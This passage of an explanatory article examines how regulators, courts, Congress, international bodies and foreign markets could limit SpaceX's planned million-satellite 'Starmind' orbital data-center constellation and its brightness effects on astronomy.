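The commissioners also have no fixed deadline to rule. In January 2026, the FCC still had not ruled on petitions to reconsider the Starlink license it granted in 2022. Such delays postpone court challenges, because opponents generally can't challenge a bureau's decision in court until the full Commission has ruled. They then have 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

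A dispute over a Fox television station in Philadelphia may show how long the full Commission can wait to review a staff decision. An advocacy group asked the D.C. Circuit to order that review, and the court told the FCC to respond (Law360, *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*). The FCC asked the court to reject the request (Law360, *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*). If the FCC wins, its commissioners will find it easier to keep a challenge to Starmind out of court by not ruling on it.

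### What the FCC has held back

*FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes a description of the Starmind order as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part". A deferral can limit a constellation. SatNews reported that the Starlink satellites on which the FCC deferred its decision in January were also intended for orbits above 600 km.

When SpaceX submits its debris plan for Starmind's upper shells, opponents should get another chance to object. They will have to argue about collisions and disposal, because the FCC has ruled out arguments about telescopes. But debris rules can also limit the number of satellites. In its 2022 Starlink license, the FCC told SpaceX to stop deploying satellites if the time its failed satellites would remain in orbit added up to 100 years, or 100 "object-years". At 1,000 km, a single dead satellite could exceed that limit because it can stay in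 orbit for centuries.

The FCC would probably choose a looser limit for Starmind, since the old one would stop deployment in the upper shells almost at once. The limit it chooses will affect how many satellites SpaceX can deploy. According to the passage of the order that Grossman quotes, SpaceX has promised to test its first satellites in orbits below other operators' systems and to steer old ones down over the ocean.

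The deployment deadlines could also limit Starmind. When a company misses a deadline, the FCC usually caps its license at the number of satellites then in operation. At the launch rate regulators have cleared so far, such a cap would limit Starmind to about 36,000 satellites at most, about 4% of its authorized size.

However, the FCC can extend its deadlines. SatNews reported that Amazon asked in January for two more years to deploy the first half of its internet constellation, about 1,618 satellites. SpaceX, which wanted no deadlines, could make a similar request. Until then, the deadlines give the company a reason to launch faster.

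The FAA could also slow Starmind considerably, because SpaceX needs it to approve many more launches. Its objections would be about noise, wildlife and air traffic near the launch sites, since it doesn't review how satellites licensed by the FCC would affect telescopes.

### Could a court overturn the license?

No lawsuit against the Starmind license was publicly known as of 6 December. Opponents would normally have to ask the full Commission to review the decision before suing, so the lack of a lawsuit is little indication of what they intend.

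Earthjustice has come closest to announcing a lawsuit. In July, it petitioned the FCC on behalf of DarkSky, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and Environment America to pause all orbital data center licenses and carry out a programmatic review, a single environmental study of the whole industry. "If we have to sue so that they comply, we will," Earthjustice lawyer Jan Hasselman said in the group's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*.

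A programmatic review would address the astronomers' complaint that the FCC looks at one constellation at a time. It could also help the companies. Earthjustice's *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) argues that the FCC could process individual applications faster once it had completed that review.

Challengers would face considerable legal obstacles. The law firm Morgan Lewis's analysis *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) identifies *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey* as their most helpful precedent. In that case, the D.C. Circuit applied NEPA to the National Science Foundation's plan to burn food waste at a research station in Antarctica. The court reasoned that officials had made the decision in the United States and that no country has recognized sovereignty over Antarctica. Both points also apply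 to a US license for satellites in space.

But *Massey* dates from 1993, and courts have since become warier of applying US laws abroad. Congress has also added the 2023 exemption for effects entirely outside US jurisdiction. Challengers would do better to focus on effects inside the United States.

The challengers' best example is probably the metal released when satellites burn up on reentry. In its 2025 *Seven County* decision, the Supreme Court said that agencies may still have to consider a project's distant effects, such as runoff that flows downstream or emissions that drift downwind. Morgan Lewis suggests that challengers could compare reentry pollution to those effects.

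The D.C. Circuit's 2024 Starlink decision need not block a challenge to the Starmind license, because Judge Neomi Rao relied on a finding about "a constellation of 7,500 Gen2 Starlink satellites", as quoted by Courthouse News. A bigger obstacle is the FCC's September vote to exempt satellite licensing from NEPA. Because the full Commission adopted that exemption, opponents can challenge it directly in an appeals court within 60 days of its official publication. That may be quicker than challenging the Starmind license.

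The AAS also has an argument outside environmental law, based on the FCC's change of position on astronomy since 2022. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency must acknowledge such a change and give good reasons for it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also decide for themselves how much power a law gives an agency, so they would not have to accept the FCC's view of its own power.

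Even a successful court challenge might not reduce the number of satellites. A court that found the FCC had misread its powers would normally return the case to the agency, which could consider astronomy and approve Starmind again. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court said that a court need not cancel an approval over a flawed environmental review unless there is reason to think a better review might have changed the decision.

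### What Congress is considering

Congress could settle the question of authority with a single sentence of legislation, but the satellite licensing bill that most worries astronomers, the Satellite and Telecommunications Streamlining Act, would give the FCC less time to consider their objections. An application could count as "deemed granted" if the FCC failed to decide it in time. In a February letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, the American Astronomical Society (2026) warned that the FCC could approve harmful constellations by accident, without reviewing their debris plans or arranging coordination with the NSF.

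The bill could affect Starmind if its time limits covered changes to existing licenses, because the upper shells depend on such a change. The AAS asked the senators to add safeguards to the bill so that operators would not miss the chance to coordinate with the NSF, but it did not oppose faster licensing itself. Such safeguards would restore the kind of condition the FCC attached in 2022 and give it a firmer legal basis.

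Other proposals would create a "mission authorization" system for activities that no agency clearly regulates, such as commercial space stations and satellite repair. Washington policymakers have worked on the idea for a decade without passing a law, according to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space* (2026). In the article, Brian Weeden of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space, calls this regulatory gap a "wicked problem".

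The White House has also told the Department of Commerce to evaluate ways of regulating new space activities (National Law Review, *Bringing Order to Orbit*, 2026). A new system could include brightness limits, but Congress would have to authorize them and decide whether they applied to constellations that already had a license.

### What international law can require

ESO wants governments to assess projects with global effects "through appropriate international mechanisms". Existing mechanisms can make governments talk to each other, but they can't make the United States revoke the license.

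The main treaty is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United States has ratified. It requires governments to authorize and supervise their companies' activities in space, and to act with "due regard" for other countries' interests. If a country believes a planned activity could harmfully interfere with its own exploration or use of space, it can request consultations.

Chile or an ESO member state could make such a request over Starmind. The US government could reply that a telescope on the ground is not an activity in space, although astronomy is plainly a way of exploring space. The treaty doesn't settle the point and creates no court that could. A related convention makes countries liable for damage their space objects cause, but it covers only injuries and damage to property, and a spoiled image hardly counts as either.

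The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is the natural place to negotiate better rules. In 2024, its members agreed to put dark and quiet skies on the agenda of its scientific subcommittee for five years, from 2025 to 2029. That gives astronomers a regular chance to raise their concerns, but the committee works by consensus, so the United States or any other member can block a recommendation. Any guidelines the committee does adopt aren't legally binding.

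The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has binding rules, but only for radio. Many large constellations must meet its deployment milestones or lose part of their claim to radio frequencies. The FCC's Starmind deadlines follow the same pattern. Losing radio rights would do SpaceX little harm, because Starmind will hardly use radio.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) could help reduce radio interference from the satellites, but it can't limit the sunlight they reflect. Its members will consider protections for radio astronomy at their next world conference, in 2027.

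### Pressure through foreign markets

The proposed EU Space Act, which the European Commission presented in June 2025, could put more direct pressure on SpaceX. It would require satellite operators, including foreign companies that serve European customers, to limit light and radio pollution. The American Astronomical Society commented on the proposal in July 2025, so US astronomers also saw a chance to influence satellite design through European law.

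The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, who could weaken it. As drafted, it would apply from 2030 and exempt satellites launched before then. SpaceX could have thousands of Starmind satellites in orbit by that date, but their replacements would have to comply if SpaceX wanted to sell computing from them in Europe.

Individual countries can also put pressure on SpaceX through market access, meaning permission to offer a service on their territory. A government can't stop satellites from passing overhead, but it can refuse permission to Starlink, which Starmind depends on to reach the ground. Chile, for example, could in principle make that permission conditional on SpaceX protecting the country's observatories. One country alone would have little influence over a global constellation and might lose a useful internet service, while the EU would have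 much more influence.

The US government may retaliate against governments that restrict SpaceX. On 28 November, SatNews reported that the FCC planned a December vote on mirroring foreign satellite rules, which presumably means treating foreign operators as their own governments treat American ones. If so, a European brightness limit could lead to matching US restrictions on European satellites. That would make regulating SpaceX less attractive, though a government that wanted dark skies might welcome a matching US limit.

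### The case against stricter control

Supporters of Starmind mainly argue that the United States must not fall behind in AI. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* describes an emerging competition with China to build data centers in space. If the FCC held back American companies, Chinese ones could still fill the same orbits, and US regulators could not limit their brightness. Strict national rules might also encourage companies to register elsewhere, as E-Space did when it filed for its huge constellation through Rwanda.

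This is a reasonable argument against a US cap on the number of satellites, but a poor one against a brightness limit. SpaceX says it is aiming for magnitude 7 anyway, and darker satellites can do nearly as much computing. The Chinese competition is also far smaller than a million satellites. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, which launched its first 12 satellites in 2025, is supposed to grow to about 2,800.

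Politicians may also welcome Starmind because it would put data centers where no one lives. Grossman quotes a BBC report that experts consider opposition to data centers on the ground a factor in the Republicans' heavy losses in the 2026 midterm elections. Starmind would benefit people who would otherwise live beside a data center, but only if it worked at scale.

There is a case for waiting for evidence before setting strict limits, which could force SpaceX into expensive changes that later prove unnecessary. The company hasn't flown a Starmind satellite and may never launch more than a small fraction of the million. But waiting works only if regulators can act on what they learn, and the FCC didn't make further launches depend on how bright the first satellites are. It also didn't require SpaceX to cover brightness in its twice-yearly reports.

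### How well have voluntary agreements worked?

For now, astronomers depend mainly on SpaceX's willingness to cooperate. The NSF has coordination agreements with SpaceX, Amazon and AST SpaceMobile, which the American Astronomical Society called "a clear example of successful inter-agency coordination". The FCC had made these agreements a condition of the companies' licenses, though, so they were not purely voluntary.

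The first Starlink satellites were about magnitude 5, and the larger V2 Mini sends 2.5 to 10 times less light to the ground than they did. The AAS acknowledges that SpaceX's changes reduced the harm to astronomy but did not eliminate it, according to The Rundown AI's *FCC clears up to 1 million SpaceX AI satellites amid crowding concerns* (2026).

The agreements have led the three companies to work on the problem, but none of them consistently meets the astronomers' limit. The agreements have worked better for radio astronomy, where SpaceX can point a transmission away from a telescope.

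Astronomers are also trying to give operators better tools. In October, the European Space Agency and the IAU's center for protecting the sky agreed to develop technical solutions together, as ESA announced in *Keeping the sky dark and quiet*. SpaceX would not be required to adopt them.

SpaceX has promised coordination and brightness mitigation for Starmind, but Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility pointed out that, in its application, SpaceX referred to mitigation techniques it had yet to develop. Astronomers will get their first chance to check the results with the prototypes due in early 2027. SpaceX plans to start mass production by the end of that year, which leaves less than 12 months to measure the prototypes, agree on any changes and build them into the design.
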